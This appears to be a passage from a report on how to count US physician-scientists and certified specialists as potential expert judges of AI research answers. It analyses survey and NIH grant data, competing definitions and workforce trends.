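Evidence from other countries and specialties mostly agrees. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada reviewed 44 studies of more than one million physicians. According to the summary in ABIM's *News and Notes*, they found that doctors who did better in examinations prescribed and screened more appropriately and had fewer complaints and lower patient mortality.

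Results are more mixed for certification itself, when researchers compare certified and uncertified doctors. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a 2013 review, describes three studies of heart patients. Chen and colleagues looked at 101,251 Medicare patients who had had heart attacks. Certified doctors were more likely to give recommended treatments such as aspirin, but their patients were no less likely to die. Norcini and colleagues found lower mortality among heart attack patients treated by certified doctors. Kelly and Hellinger found a benefit for heart attack patients who did not have surgery, but none for patients who had bypass surgery or cardiac catheterisation.

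These comparisons are harder to interpret than those based on scores, because doctors choose whether to certify. In a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, ABIM researchers compared internists 20 years after they first certified and found that those who had kept up their certification did better on standard measures of care than those who had not. 2 Minute Medicine's *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient* points out that the researchers didn't observe the care directly or examine the effect of where the doctors worked. A large hospital group might require its doctors to stay certified and also send them reminders when a patient's blood test is due. The reminders would then improve care, but the improvement would look like an effect of certification.

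The studies support using examination scores, and to a lesser extent certificates, as evidence that a doctor knows common adult medicine. But they measured how well doctors treat patients, not how well they mark someone else's answers. A hospitalist may reliably choose the right antibiotic and still overlook an error in a fluent AI answer, particularly when marking hundreds of answers. Most of the patients were also older adults with common conditions, so the results are weak evidence about rare diseases in children, where certified judges are scarcest.

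### Specialist registers in other countries

Countries record specialists differently, which makes international totals hard to compare. In the United Kingdom, a doctor must be on the General Medical Council's specialist register to take a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service. General practitioners have a separate register, whereas the ABMS total includes 106,055 diplomates in family medicine, the nearest American equivalent. British doctors can stay on the specialist register after giving up their licence to practise, so being on it, like holding an American certificate, does not show that a doctor still practises.

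In Germany, regional medical chambers award the specialist title, *Facharzt*, after several years of training and an oral examination. General practice is one of the specialties. The title doesn't expire, but doctors must belong to their chamber, which records whether they are working. The chambers' statistics can therefore separate active specialists from retired ones, unlike the ABMS total.

Australian specialists must renew their registration every year and show that they have practised recently. The government's *Whole of Medical Workforce Supply and Demand Study* (2026), which projects the number of doctors from 2024 to 2048, covers only those currently doing clinical work. That restriction is right for finding working clinicians, but the study puts all specialists in one group and excludes doctors who have moved entirely into research, who may be the best judges of research-grade answers.

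## Who counts as a physician-scientist

A physician-scientist is a doctor for whom research is a main part of the job. Researchers disagree about how much research a doctor must do to qualify, and some define the term by degree, employer or grants instead. Depending on the definition, the United States has anywhere from fewer than 5,000 physician-scientists to more than 130,000. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce*, one speaker said that physician-scientists make up 1.3% of US physicians, and another said that 14% do research.

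| Definition | US count | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Research is the doctor's main professional activity | 12,289 | Active physicians in 2020 |
| Any working time on research | about 131,000 | 14% of active physicians |
| More than a tenth of working time on research | about 21,500 | 2.3% of active physicians |
| More than half of working time on research | about 4,700 | 0.5% of active physicians |
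| First R01-equivalent grant from NIH | 559 a year | Doctors who won one in 2020 |
| MD-PhD graduate | 10,591 | Graduates over 50 years, including some who have retired or died |
| Full-time medical school faculty | 140,983 | Faculty with a medical degree in 2020 |

The three counts based on working time apply shares from a 2022 survey to the 937,035 active physicians of 2020.

### Research as the main activity

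The American Medical Association (AMA) regularly asks US doctors, members or not, to name their major professional activity. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* (Garrison and Ley, 2022) reports that 12,289 doctors, or 1.3% of active physicians, answered "medical research" in 2020, which covers both funded and unfunded research. AAMC's *What's your specialty?* gives 12,357 for 2021, when 819,007 doctors named patient care, 12,248 named teaching and 106,046 named something else.

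A doctor can name only one main activity, so a cardiologist who sees patients three days a week and runs a trial on the other two counts under patient care. Garrison and Ley also warn that the AMA may miss researchers who don't return the questionnaire. Other researchers may be in the "something else" group, which can include doctors who work for drug companies.

According to AAMC's *Commonly Used Abbreviations*, active physicians hold a US licence, have finished their training and work more than 20 hours a week in patient care, teaching, research or administration. AAMC counts residents and fellows separately, so its total of active physicians excludes a fellow who spends a whole year in a laboratory. It also excludes full-time scientists who have given up their medical licences.

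The number of active physicians had grown to 1,044,078 by 2025, of whom 905,452 were in direct patient care, according to AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). The remaining 139,000 or so include doctors whose main activity is research, along with teachers, administrators and others.

### Any time spent on research

The 14% figure comes from AAMC's 2022 National Sample Survey of Physicians, which asked 5,917 doctors what percentage of a typical work week they spent on research and other activities. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Engaged in Research in the US* (Browne, 2024) counted anyone who reported any research time as a research-engaged physician. The 95% confidence interval is 12.6% to 15.5%, or about 118,000 to 145,000 doctors.

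Most research-engaged physicians do little research. Browne found that 83.6% spent 10% of their time or less on it, 12.8% spent between 11% and 50%, and 3.6% spent more than half. They worked an average of 49 hours a week, so a tenth of their time is about five hours. Only 29 respondents spent more than half their time on research. The confidence interval for that group's share of all physicians is 0.3% to 0.9%, or 2,800 to 8,400 doctors.

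Other accounts word these shares differently. The workshop summary gives "almost 4 percent" for the group above half, and rounding this to 4% gives 5,200 doctors instead of 4,700. Vyas and Armstrong, in *Physician-Scientist to Research-Engaged Physician*, a commentary published with Browne's letter, write that more than three quarters spent "less than 10%" of their time on research. Browne's discussion uses the same phrase, but her lowest group includes doctors who answered exactly 10%. There may be many of them, because people tend to choose round numbers when they estimate their own time.

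Browne could not check what respondents meant by research. Among research-engaged physicians, 83.6% said they did clinical research, 20.7% educational research, 16.7% health services research, 14.5% translational research (which turns laboratory findings into treatments) and 6.7% basic science. About a third did more than one type. The AAMC's brief on the survey includes quality improvement in the "other" category, so a doctor who tracks how quickly her clinic follows up abnormal test results might count as research-engaged.

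That brief calls all 14% "physician scientists", though a footnote says some may be only peripherally involved in research. AAMC's *Physician-Scientists in Academic Medicine* is just as inclusive, defining them as doctors who "contribute to scientific investigation as part of their careers", with no minimum time commitment. Browne is more careful, reserving "physician-scientist" for the 0.5% to 1% of respondents who might qualify based on the time they spend on research.

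### Why the survey finds fewer full-time researchers

The AMA counted 12,289 doctors whose main activity is research, but the survey implies that only about 4,700 spend more than half their time on it. Only 29 of the survey's respondents were above half, compared with about 78 if the share had been 1.3%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because even the top of the confidence interval, 8,400, is well below the AMA count.

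Part of the gap probably exists because the two sources asked different questions. A doctor's main activity can take up less than half of her time. A doctor who spends 45% of the week on research, 35% with patients and 20% teaching would probably tell the AMA that research is her main activity, but she falls in the 11% to 50% group in Browne's letter. So does a doctor who divides her time equally between research and patients. The survey also asked doctors to divide their week among several activities, so the head of a laboratory might have entered time spent hiring staff as administration and time with doctoral students as teaching, rather than research.

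Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the two counts to match, about 7,600 of the roughly 16,800 doctors who spend between 11% and 50% of their time on research, or 45%, would have to call research their main activity. That seems too many for a group that includes people who do research one day a week.

The survey may also have reached too few researchers. For the first round in 2019, an outside firm invited 86,951 doctors from commercial panels of healthcare professionals, paid those who took part, and closed the survey once it had 6,000 responses (AAMC, 2020). A doctor who runs a laboratory is probably less likely to join such a panel than one who sees patients all week. AAMC invited eligible respondents from that round to take part again in 2022, and they made up 2,429 of the 5,917 doctors in the second round.

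AAMC weighted the answers to match the AMA's records on sex, age, specialty and whether a doctor had trained abroad. Those weights would not correct the results if too few researchers within a specialty responded. The AMA also asks doctors about their main activity, so AAMC could probably test this explanation by comparing the two sets of answers.

The AMA count also has errors. It may miss researchers who didn't return the questionnaire, in which case the true gap is larger. Out-of-date records may still list doctors under research after they have gone back to full-time practice, which would make the gap smaller. These sources include no estimate of either error, so 12,289 is best read as approximate.

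### Grants, degrees and faculty posts

Another approach is to count doctors who hold NIH grants. NIH funds independent investigators mainly through R01-equivalent grants, and Garrison and Ley treat winning one as recognition that the recipient has identified a significant problem and a workable way to study it. In 2020, 559 doctors won their first such grant, 344 with only a medical degree and 215 with both an MD and a PhD. Garrison and Ley could not give the current total number of doctors holding these grants because NIH had stopped publishing the necessary data by degree.

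A rough estimate of how many doctors hold these grants depends on how long they keep them. Garrison and Ley's figures for 2010, 2015 and 2020 average about 475 first awards to doctors a year. If recipients keep NIH funding for 10 to 20 years, there would be roughly 4,700 to 9,500 of them at any time. Few could keep it much longer, because doctors are about 46 on average when they win their first award. The estimate leaves out doctors whose research is funded only by companies or charities. It also leaves out most doctors on career development awards, which pay for protected research time before a first independent grant. NIH supported at least 3,000 doctors a year on those awards.

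MD-PhD graduates are easier to identify, but many physician-scientists never earned a PhD. Doctors without one won 62% of the first R01-equivalent grants that went to doctors in 2020, and they make up 91% of research-engaged physicians. The degree does predict research, though. *MD-PhD program graduates' engagement in research* (Andriole, Grbic and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,297 people who graduated between 1991 and 2010 and had finished their clinical training by 2015. Of these, 78% did some research, and those who did spent an average of 49.9% of their time on it.

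Having a PhD is a weaker sign that a doctor is a physician-scientist. In the AAMC's survey, 4.2% of physicians had one, which would be about 39,000 doctors nationally, and only a third of them did any research. That national figure is nearly four times the number of MD-PhD programme graduates Brass and Akabas counted over 50 years, so most doctors with a PhD probably earned it separately from their medical degree or in another country.

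Medical school faculty are the largest group. Garrison and Ley count 137,345 doctors with full-time posts in clinical departments in 2020 and 3,638 in basic science departments. This total of about 141,000 is close to the number of research-engaged physicians, but the two groups only partly overlap. AAMC found that 24% of doctors with an academic affiliation did any research, compared with 8% of other doctors. The share may be higher among full-time faculty, since affiliation also includes doctors without full-time posts. Still, many faculty members spend nearly all their time treating patients or teaching. Counting only faculty would also leave out the 38% of research-engaged physicians, about 49,000 doctors, who have no academic affiliation.

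### A proposal for clearer names

Vyas and Armstrong suggest using "research-engaged physician" for the whole 14% and dividing the group according to how research fits into a doctor's work:

- A research-focused physician spends a substantial share of their time on research outside clinical practice.
- A research-enabled physician uses research as a tool in their own practice, for example to study a pattern they have noticed among their patients.
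- A research-supplemented physician takes part in clinical trials or other research to supplement their practice.

Some would reserve "physician-scientist" for an independent investigator with NIH funding who works on fundamental discovery. The term acquired this sense in the second half of the twentieth century, when doctors with NIH grants ran laboratories that studied the molecular causes of disease.

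There are good reasons to keep the term narrow. Concern about a shortage of physician-scientists rests largely on data about NIH-funded investigators, and counting every doctor who does some research would make the shortage seem to disappear without adding anyone to a laboratory. A laboratory scientist needs years of research training and protected research time, whereas a doctor can enrol patients in a trial without either. If the term covered both, a medical school could claim to train physician-scientists when it only teaches students to recruit trial participants.

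The objection to the narrow term is that it defines a skill by the funder and subject of a doctor's research. Garrison and Ley cite a study by Dickler and colleagues, who found that 67% of NIH grant holders with an MD did clinical research, defined as research on people or human tissue. Some of that work counts as fundamental discovery, but the term would exclude a doctor who compares two approved drugs, even if she had an NIH grant. It would also exclude a doctor who designs cancer trials for a company, however skilled she is.

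Vyas and Armstrong don't define a "substantial" share of time, so nobody can yet count the people in their categories. About 21,500 doctors would qualify as research-focused or as physician-scientists if the threshold were a tenth of working time, and about 4,700 if it were half. Vyas and Armstrong call for standard terms and measures, and for studies that follow doctors over time.

### Three hard examples

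Suppose three doctors have offered to judge an AI system's research proposals. The first is a rheumatologist in private practice who spends half a day a week enrolling patients in a drug company's trial. The second trained as a kidney specialist, learned laboratory research during her fellowship and now runs a medical school laboratory full-time on an R01 grant. She has kept her licence but has not seen a patient for ten years. The third is a general internist at a medical school who spends 70% of his time using insurance records to study whether patients discharged early are more likely to return to hospital. He has a master's degree in epidemiology, and a charity funds his work.

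| Definition | Rheumatologist | Laboratory head | Internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is the main activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any research time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of working time | No | Yes | Yes |
| NIH grant holder | No | Yes | No |
| MD-PhD graduate | No | No | No |
| Full-time medical school faculty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vyas and Armstrong's category | Research-supplemented | Physician-scientist | Research-focused |

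The rheumatologist knows how trials work in practice. If an AI system proposed a study in which people with arthritis had to stop all their painkillers for a month, she could say that hardly anyone would join. But the company chose the comparison treatment and decided how many patients to enrol, so her work may never have required her to ask whether a trial can answer its question. Some doctors at trial sites help design the studies, but counting everyone who spends any time on research groups them with doctors who only enrol patients.

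The laboratory head is the only one of the three who meets Vyas and Armstrong's narrow definition, but she no longer practises medicine. Her situation is fairly common among surgeons who lead research. *From Bedside to Bench Without Return* (2026) covers 4,511 principal investigators who led NIH surgery grants in 2009, 2014, 2019 and 2024. In 2024, 93.2% of those with a medical degree held clinical credentials, but only 66.6% received payments from Medicare. The gap was about 27 percentage points, up from about 23 in 2014.

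A surgeon without Medicare payments may still operate, for example on younger patients with private insurance, and a surgeon who operates only once a month may receive them. The study excluded paediatric surgeons and surgeons in the Veterans Affairs system, for whom Medicare payments would be a particularly poor guide to practice. The figures therefore show only roughly how many of these investigators still practise, and they may not apply to other specialties. They do show that a developer can't infer recent clinical work from a licence, a board certificate and an NIH grant.

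The holder of an NIH surgery grant is not necessarily a surgeon, or even a doctor. In 2024, investigators with only an MD led 40.8% of these grants, those with both an MD and a PhD led 24.9%, and people without a medical degree led about a third.

The laboratory head's distance from patients matters more for some questions than for others. If an AI system suggests testing the boy's gene variant in skin cells, she is the most likely of the three to spot the flaw. She would be less reliable at judging whether doctors could fit a proposed kidney trial into a normal dialysis session, since practice may have changed in ten years.

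The internist is good at spotting a different kind of error. An AI system might read hospital records, find that people taking a certain drug are less likely to develop dementia, and conclude that the drug is protective. He would ask whether doctors avoid prescribing it to people whose memory is already failing, which would produce the same pattern even if the drug did nothing. The narrow definition leaves him out, and so do the definitions based on NIH grants and MD-PhD degrees. *What types of research are physician scientists conducting?*, published by Becker's, gives the AAMC survey's results by degree. Among research-engaged physicians, 20% of those without a PhD did health services research and 4% did basic science, compared with 8% and 25% of those with a PhD. A developer who recruited only doctors with a PhD would therefore get a larger share of laboratory scientists and a smaller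 share of people like the internist.

### The best definition for finding judges

Doctors learn to judge research-grade reasoning mainly by designing studies, defending them to critics and finding out what went wrong. The best definition of a physician-scientist would therefore be a doctor who has led research, whoever funded it.

No national count measures that directly. The closest is the count of doctors whose main professional activity is research, about 12,300. It includes the laboratory head and the internist but not the rheumatologist, and it doesn't depend on a doctor's degree, employer or source of funding. These doctors have probably planned studies of their own, though some will have worked only on other people's. The count is also large enough not to rest on a few dozen survey answers.

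This definition leaves out some good judges. A cancer specialist who sees patients for most of the week may also have designed several important trials, and she may be a better judge of a new trial than someone who works only in a laboratory. The 21,500 doctors who spend more than a tenth of their time on research are a reasonable upper figure that would include most people like her. Counting all 131,000 research-engaged physicians would mostly add people who do research for five hours a week or less, many of whom may never have designed a study.

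An NIH grant is better evidence about an individual than any time-based measure, because other scientists have reviewed the holder's plan and judged it worth funding. It is less useful for a headcount, because it misses the internist and many company researchers, and NIH doesn't regularly publish the number of holders by degree.

A developer choosing judges can look at each doctor's record instead of relying on a category. The most useful evidence is a study in the field of the question that the doctor designed and led within the past few years. For the boy's gene variant, a suitable judge would be someone who has tested variants in liver-like cells. For a trial of blood thinners in pregnant women on dialysis, it would be someone who has run trials in pregnancy or kidney disease and, ideally, still treats such patients.

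## Whether the US physician-scientist workforce is shrinking

In 2011, 13,557 US doctors named research as their main professional activity. By 2020 the number had fallen 9% to 12,289, or by about 140 doctors a year. But more doctors won a first major NIH grant in 2020 than in 2010.

People who say that the workforce is shrinking can mean that there are fewer physician-scientists, that they make up a smaller share of doctors or of researchers, or that they are growing older while too few young doctors join them. There is good evidence that their share of doctors has fallen and that they start independent research later than they did in the 1980s. There is fair evidence of a modest fall in their number. Their share of NIH-funded researchers has barely changed since the early 1990s.

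### Warnings since 1979

In 1979 James Wyngaarden, who later became director of NIH, called physician-scientists "an endangered species". He had noticed that doctors made up a shrinking share of applicants for NIH project grants, while applicants with PhDs had multiplied. Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, write that he also pointed to a sharp fall in research fellowships for doctors. Both trends concerned applicants and trainees, and both could have occurred while the number of working physician-scientists stayed the same.

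In a 2014 report, NIH's Physician-Scientist Workforce Working Group counted about 9,000 physician-scientists who had NIH funding between 2008 and 2012. Its definition included dentists, veterinarians and nurses with research doctorates, but 8,278 of those counted had a medical degree. The number with a medical degree had stayed "remarkably steady" for decades, but their share of the biomedical workforce had fallen since the 1970s and their average age had risen. The group also saw fewer applicants for early-career awards and expected the physician-scientist workforce to decline significantly once the older generation retired.

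### The number of people

The longest record is the AMA's count of doctors whose main activity is research. Garrison and Deschamps tracked this count from 1982 to 2011, and Garrison and Ley continued it to 2020.

| Year | Doctors whose main activity is research | Share of active physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 16,743 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 23,268 | 4.6% |
| 1986 | 17,847 | 3.4% |
| 1995 | 14,340 | 2.2% |
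| 2007 | 14,490 | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 13,557 | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 13,123 | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 12,289 | 1.3% |

The figure for 1985 looks wrong. The count rose by about 6,500 in three years and then dropped by 5,400 in one. Nearly a quarter of all physician-scientists can hardly have stopped doing research within a year, so the AMA probably changed how it counted or classified them. Some writers still measure the decline from that peak. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Research Career Intentions Among US Medical Students*, for example, compares 4.6% of physicians in 1985 with 1.6% "today", although the share had already fallen to 1.3% by 2020. The number of researchers fell by 47% measured from 1985, but by 27% measured from 1982 and 31% from 1986.

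The number of physician-scientists fell by about 3,500 between 1986 and 1995, stayed between 14,300 and 14,700 until 2007, and then dropped another 2,200 by 2020. AAMC's figure for 2021, 12,357, is slightly higher than the 2020 figure, but one year is too little to show that the decline has ended.

Trainees may account for some of the decline since 2007. According to Garrison and Deschamps, the AMA's research category includes doctors in research fellowships. Garrison and Ley report that the number of doctors without a PhD on NIH's institutional training grants fell from about 1,700 in the mid-2000s to 1,111 in 2011. If many of those trainees had told the AMA that research was their main activity, the number of established researchers would have fallen less than the total.

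The AMA count could also fall without anyone leaving research if busy doctors became less likely to return the questionnaire. Garrison and Ley don't report how the response rate has changed. Their sources also changed when the AMA stopped printing its annual volumes in 2015, though the count shows no sudden jump at that point. The 9% fall over nine years is small enough that these problems could explain part of it, but they are less likely to explain the fall of more than a quarter since 1982.

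### The share of physicians

Researchers' share of US physicians has fallen faster than their number because the total number of active physicians grew, from 869,623 in 2011 to 937,035 in 2020. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, their share would still have fallen from 1.56% to 1.45%. It fell to 1.31% because the number of researchers also declined.

The number of active physicians has kept growing. AAMC reports 1,010,892 for 2023 (*2024 Key Findings and Definitions*, 2024) and 1,044,078 for 2025. If about 12,300 doctors still have research as their main activity, their share is now close to 1.2%. Garrison and Ley's total for active physicians drops by 54,000 between 2012 and 2013, probably also because of a change in method, so small changes from year to year mean little.

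A smaller share does not reduce the number of doctors available to judge research-grade answers, but it may affect recruitment, because medical students who never meet a doctor with a laboratory are less likely to think of running one. At the National Academy of Medicine workshop in September 2025, the Nobel laureate Robert Lefkowitz said that clinical departments now have few scientifically minded faculty who could serve as role models.

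### The share of researchers

Wyngaarden's concern about applicants proved justified for doctors without a PhD. Garrison and Deschamps found that these doctors' share of first-time applications for R01-equivalent grants fell from 20.4% in 1985 to 13.1% in 2011. Over the same years, the share from doctors with a PhD rose from 5.6% to 11.0%, so the share from all physicians fell only from 26.0% to 24.1%.

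Physicians did better among the winners, receiving 24.2% of first awards in 1985 and 27.8% in 2011. Garrison and Deschamps nevertheless write in their abstract that physicians make up a smaller percentage of recipients than 30 years earlier. Their table, which starts in 1985, supports that only for physicians without a PhD, whose share fell from 17.2% to 15.9%.

The next table continues the series, with figures from Garrison and Ley up to 2020 and from NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* after that. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

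| Fiscal year | MD only | MD-PhD | All physicians | All first-time recipients | Physicians' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 282 | 216 | 498 | 1,877 | 26.5% |
| 2015 | 219 | 148 | 367 | 1,523 | 24.1% |
| 2020 | 344 | 215 | 559 | 2,243 | 24.9% |
| 2021 | 373 | 215 | 588 | 2,477 | 23.7% |
| 2022 | 318 | 236 | 554 | 2,526 | 21.9% |
| 2023 | 370 | 212 | 582 | 2,465 | 23.6% |
| 2024 | 369 | 189 | 558 | 2,254 | 24.8% |
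| 2025 | 283 | 171 | 454 | 1,735 | 26.2% |

The two sources may not define first awards identically. Even Garrison's two papers differ, with the earlier one listing 488 awards to physicians in 2010 and the later one 498. A difference of that size would not change the pattern. Physicians have won about a quarter of first awards throughout, and the number they win has risen and fallen with everyone else's. Between 2015 and 2020, when NIH's budget grew by 37%, first awards rose by 52% for physicians and 47% overall.

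*A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation* (Busse, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by NIH staff, reported a similar result for all NIH investigators, including those who already had grants. The percentage with a medical degree stayed close to its average between 1992 and 2017. The share with both an MD and a PhD more than tripled, while the share with only an MD peaked in 2006 and fell continuously from 2010. The 2014 working group, by contrast, described a steady fall since the 1970s. Both findings could be correct if most of the fall came before 1992, or if the decline was mainly among researchers without NIH grants.

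The shift from MDs to MD-PhDs changes the group's expertise. In the study by Dickler and colleagues, 43% of NIH grant holders with both degrees did clinical research, compared with 67% of those with an MD alone. If the shift continues, a developer would find it easier to recruit physician-scientists who can judge a proposed disease mechanism, but harder to recruit ones who can judge a trial.

### The fall in new grants in 2025

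First awards to physicians fell by 19% in 2025, from 558 to 454, while those to PhD scientists fell by 24%, so physicians' share of the total rose slightly. The fall affected experienced investigators too. According to NIH, the number of people winning a new R01-equivalent grant fell by 24%, from 7,720 to 5,885, although 8% more people applied.

NIH attributes the fall partly to a change in how it funds grants. It usually funds a five-year grant one year at a time, from each year's budget. Starting in June 2025, it had to spend half of its remaining money for new and renewed project grants on grants funded in full at the start.

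Suppose NIH has $10 million for new grants, each costing $500,000 a year for five years. If it pays for one year at a time, it can start 20 grants. If it must use half the money to pay for grants in full, that $5 million covers only two grants at $2.5 million each. The other $5 million covers the first year of ten more, for a total of 12.

The effect should be temporary. NIH will owe nothing more on the two grants it has paid for, so it will have more money for new ones in later years. With a steady budget, the number of new grants would eventually return to about its earlier level. If first awards to physicians are still far below 550 several years from now, something else must be the cause.

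There are already signs of other causes. The total number of first-time recipients fell by 9% in 2024, before the new rule, though the number of physicians among them fell by only 4%. CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026) reports that NIH eliminated billions of dollars of funding in 2025 and often cancelled the meetings at which scientists review applications. It also describes a *JAMA* study in which Yale researchers counted all principal investigators with NIH grants. The count grew from 41,357 in 2016 to 52,137 in 2024, then fell to 50,043 in 2025, the first fall in a decade.

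The number of grant holders fell by only 4% while the number of first-time recipients fell by 23%, because most grants run for several years. Among physicians, losing 104 new grant holders in one year likewise makes little difference to a group that numbered about 8,300 around 2010, but losing that many every year for a decade would remove up to 1,000.

### An older group with fewer young members

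In 1985, MDs without a PhD were 38.2 years old on average when they won their first R01-equivalent grant. That average rose to 45.1 in 2011 and 46.1 in 2020. The average for MD-PhDs rose from 37.0 to 44.3 and then 45.5 over the same years. For 2025, NIH gives an average of 44.9 for MDs, lower than in 2020, and 46.0 for MD-PhDs, slightly higher.

Starting later shortens a research career. A doctor who wins her first grant at 38 and stops research at 68 has 30 years as an independent researcher, while one who wins it at 46 and stops at the same age has 22. To keep the same number of grant holders, NIH would need about 36% more new ones each year. Physicians received 25% more first awards in 2020 than in 1985, which would offset much of this, but as recently as 2015 they received fewer than in 1985. Doctors may also leave research early. Dickler and colleagues found that MDs were less likely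 than PhDs to apply for a second R01 grant, even if they had won the first.

The age of the whole group is harder to track. The 2014 working group found that it had risen for a decade, and *Waning Ranks of Physician-Scientists* (Shaikh-Lesko) reported that the number aged 60 and over was growing. *Evaluating factors impacting early career physician-scientists' decisions to continue research careers* (Farhat, Obradovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of investigators in their forties has fallen from about 7,000 to 3,800, but doesn't give the years. Part of this ageing is common to all doctors. The AAMC found that 24.3% of active physicians were 65 or older in 2025, up from 23.4% in 2023.

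The number of younger doctors preparing for research has recovered in some programmes but not in others. NIH's two main career development awards for clinicians supported 2,233 people in 2005, 1,642 in 2016 and 2,070 in 2020, so the working group's warning about fewer applicants came when numbers were near their lowest for that period. But NIH's scheme for repaying researchers' student loans received 30% fewer applications from MDs in 2020 than in 2011, and the decline continued after NIH's budget started growing again. The number of physicians winning individual postdoctoral fellowships has never recovered either. About 300 MDs a year won one in the late 1980s, but since 2011 about 50 physicians a year have, including MD-PhDs.

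The workshop summary quotes a 2014 estimate that 1,000 people must enter the pipeline every year to keep the workforce steady, but does not specify what counts as entering. If the estimate refers to the start of training, at least 400 of them would have to be doctors who take up research later, since only about 600 students enter MD-PhD programmes each year.

### Evidence of growth

Several trends suggest that the supply of physician-scientists is growing. Garrison and Ley report that MD-PhD enrolment rose from 5,010 in 2011–2012 to 5,830 in 2020–2021. The number of MDs with full-time posts in the clinical departments of medical schools rose 31%, from 95,188 in 2011 to 124,946 in 2020. Over the same period, the share of graduating medical students who had worked on a research project with a faculty member rose from 66.3% to 82.5%, and the share who had submitted a research paper as an author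 rose from 40.6% to 55.1%.

Faculty growth is the weakest of these as evidence about research. Garrison and Ley attribute it to new medical schools, the expansion of existing ones, and probably new hospital affiliations and medical practices, all of which create jobs for doctors who treat patients. In basic science departments, where research is a larger part of the job, the number of physicians rose only from 3,559 to 3,638, and the number of MD-PhDs fell by 8.5%.

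Many researchers did research as students, but most students who do research don't make a career of it. Sam Gill is president of the Doris Duke Foundation, which has spent about $320 million on physician-scientists over 25 years. He told the workshop that fewer than 10% of students became career researchers after brief research exposure. Students may also join a project mainly to strengthen their applications for competitive residencies.

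Students' plans are also mixed evidence. In 2016, 61.5% of new medical students expected to do some research in their careers. Among the 2020 graduates, most of whom started in 2016, 51.0% did. The share planning to do research full-time or to a significant extent fell less, from about 26% of all the new students to about 24% of the graduates. Most of the students who changed their minds had probably never planned to do much research.

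MD-PhD enrolment is the best of these measures, since most graduates go on to do some research. But enrolment counts everyone in training, so part of its growth may only reflect students taking longer to finish. *Residency matches of MD-PhD versus MD-only students* also cites estimates that 15% to 30% of graduates from NIH-funded programmes leave the physician-scientist track. Students who enrolled in 2020 will not reach the usual age for a first major grant until about 2040.

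Enrolment may now be falling. PJ Utz of Stanford told the workshop that his university's NIH-funded programme had lost 3% of its places in the previous year and that he expected a further 10% to 15% fall across 34 MD-PhD programmes.

### Why doctors give up research

Training takes longer than it used to. Garrison and Ley cite an estimate that physician-scientists win their first NIH grant 15 years after their medical degree. A doctor who spends several of those years in full-time clinical work also has to catch up on advances in the field.

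Evidence is mixed for the common view that student debt is to blame. Garrison and Deschamps describe one study in which the link between debt and academic posts disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between graduates. In another study, of MD-PhD graduates only, the link remained. Debt also can't easily explain the decline after 2011. The percentage of graduates who owed money fell from 86% to 73% by 2020, and median debt among those who owed money rose by only 9% after inflation between 2011 and 2019.

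Hospitals' need for clinical income is probably more important. David Ginsburg of the University of Michigan told the workshop that health systems judge doctors mainly by relative value units, which measure the billable care they provide, so time in the laboratory doesn't count. NIH's career development awards require doctors to spend 75% of their time on research, but Garrison and Deschamps note that the awards often can't cover 75% of a physician's salary. The hospital or the doctor must make up the difference, and many health systems have operating margins of only 1% to 2%, according to discussion at the workshop.

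Early-career researchers have recently become less likely to win NIH grants. Among early-stage investigators (those within ten years of finishing their training who have not yet had a major grant), 29.8% of applicants for a new R01-equivalent grant won one in 2023, compared with 18.9% in 2025. Garrison and Deschamps found that doctors' interest in research careers, their training and their grant applications all rose while NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and fell when growth stopped. The next period of growth fits this pattern only partly. First awards to physicians rose after 2015, but the AMA count fell by nearly 600 doctors between 2018 and 2020 while the budget was still rising.

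A survey of doctors who had chosen research training suggests that funding worries affect even committed researchers. Gallagher, Kazmierczak and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating physician-scientist careers*, contacted 700 current and former trainees on ABIM's research pathway, which replaces some clinical training with research. Of the 97 graduates who replied, 61% had academic posts in which they spent at least half their time on research. Most of the graduates were confident in their research skills (81%) and clinical skills (95%), but only 41% were confident of succeeding as physician-scientists. Most of those who were unsure or pessimistic worried about funding.

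Only 15% of those contacted replied, and doctors who had stayed in research may have been more likely to reply, so the 61% figure may be too high. Graduates from before 2017 worked in much the same settings as later ones, which is weak evidence against a recent collapse in retention.

### Doctors who think about leaving

Jennifer Kwan of Yale told the workshop that 49% of 260 early-career physician-scientists surveyed in summer 2024 had considered leaving their career. The published paper, by Farhat, Kwan and others, reports the same percentage from 230 complete responses.

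Respondents reported only whether, during the past six months, they had considered leaving academic medicine within the next two years, which is narrower than that summary suggests. Of the same respondents, 65% put their chance of staying for the next five years above 75%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% had considered leaving but still expected to stay. Some of those who leave will join drug companies, where they may still design studies and would remain qualified to judge research-grade answers.

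Those who had thought about leaving most often blamed burnout or unhappiness (35%), stress (35%) and lack of funding (30%). Among the whole sample, 63% had difficulty balancing clinical and scientific work.

Farhat and colleagues emailed the survey to department chairs at 110 institutions and asked them to pass it on. The number of doctors who received it is unknown, so the response rate can't be calculated. The paper's 69% completion rate is the share of people starting the survey who gave usable answers. The researchers acknowledge that unhappy doctors may have been more likely to respond. Doctors who had already left academic medicine were unlikely to hear of the survey. Of the respondents, 46% worked in the Northeast and only 6% were in surgical specialties. The researchers had not tested the questionnaire beforehand.

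The survey was also done only once, so it can't show whether more doctors think about leaving now than ten years ago. It shows that many early-career physician-scientists are unhappy, but subtracting half of them from a workforce forecast would be wrong.

### The National Academy of Medicine initiative

The National Academy of Medicine published its summary of the workshop in May 2026 and has since begun work on two of the workshop's themes. The academy's *NAM Initiative Will Strengthen Physician-Scientist Workforce and Advance Biomedical Innovation* describes one working group on mentorship and another on financing, which aims to make research careers less dependent on income from treating patients. Two of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, Kwan and Evan Noch, are members.

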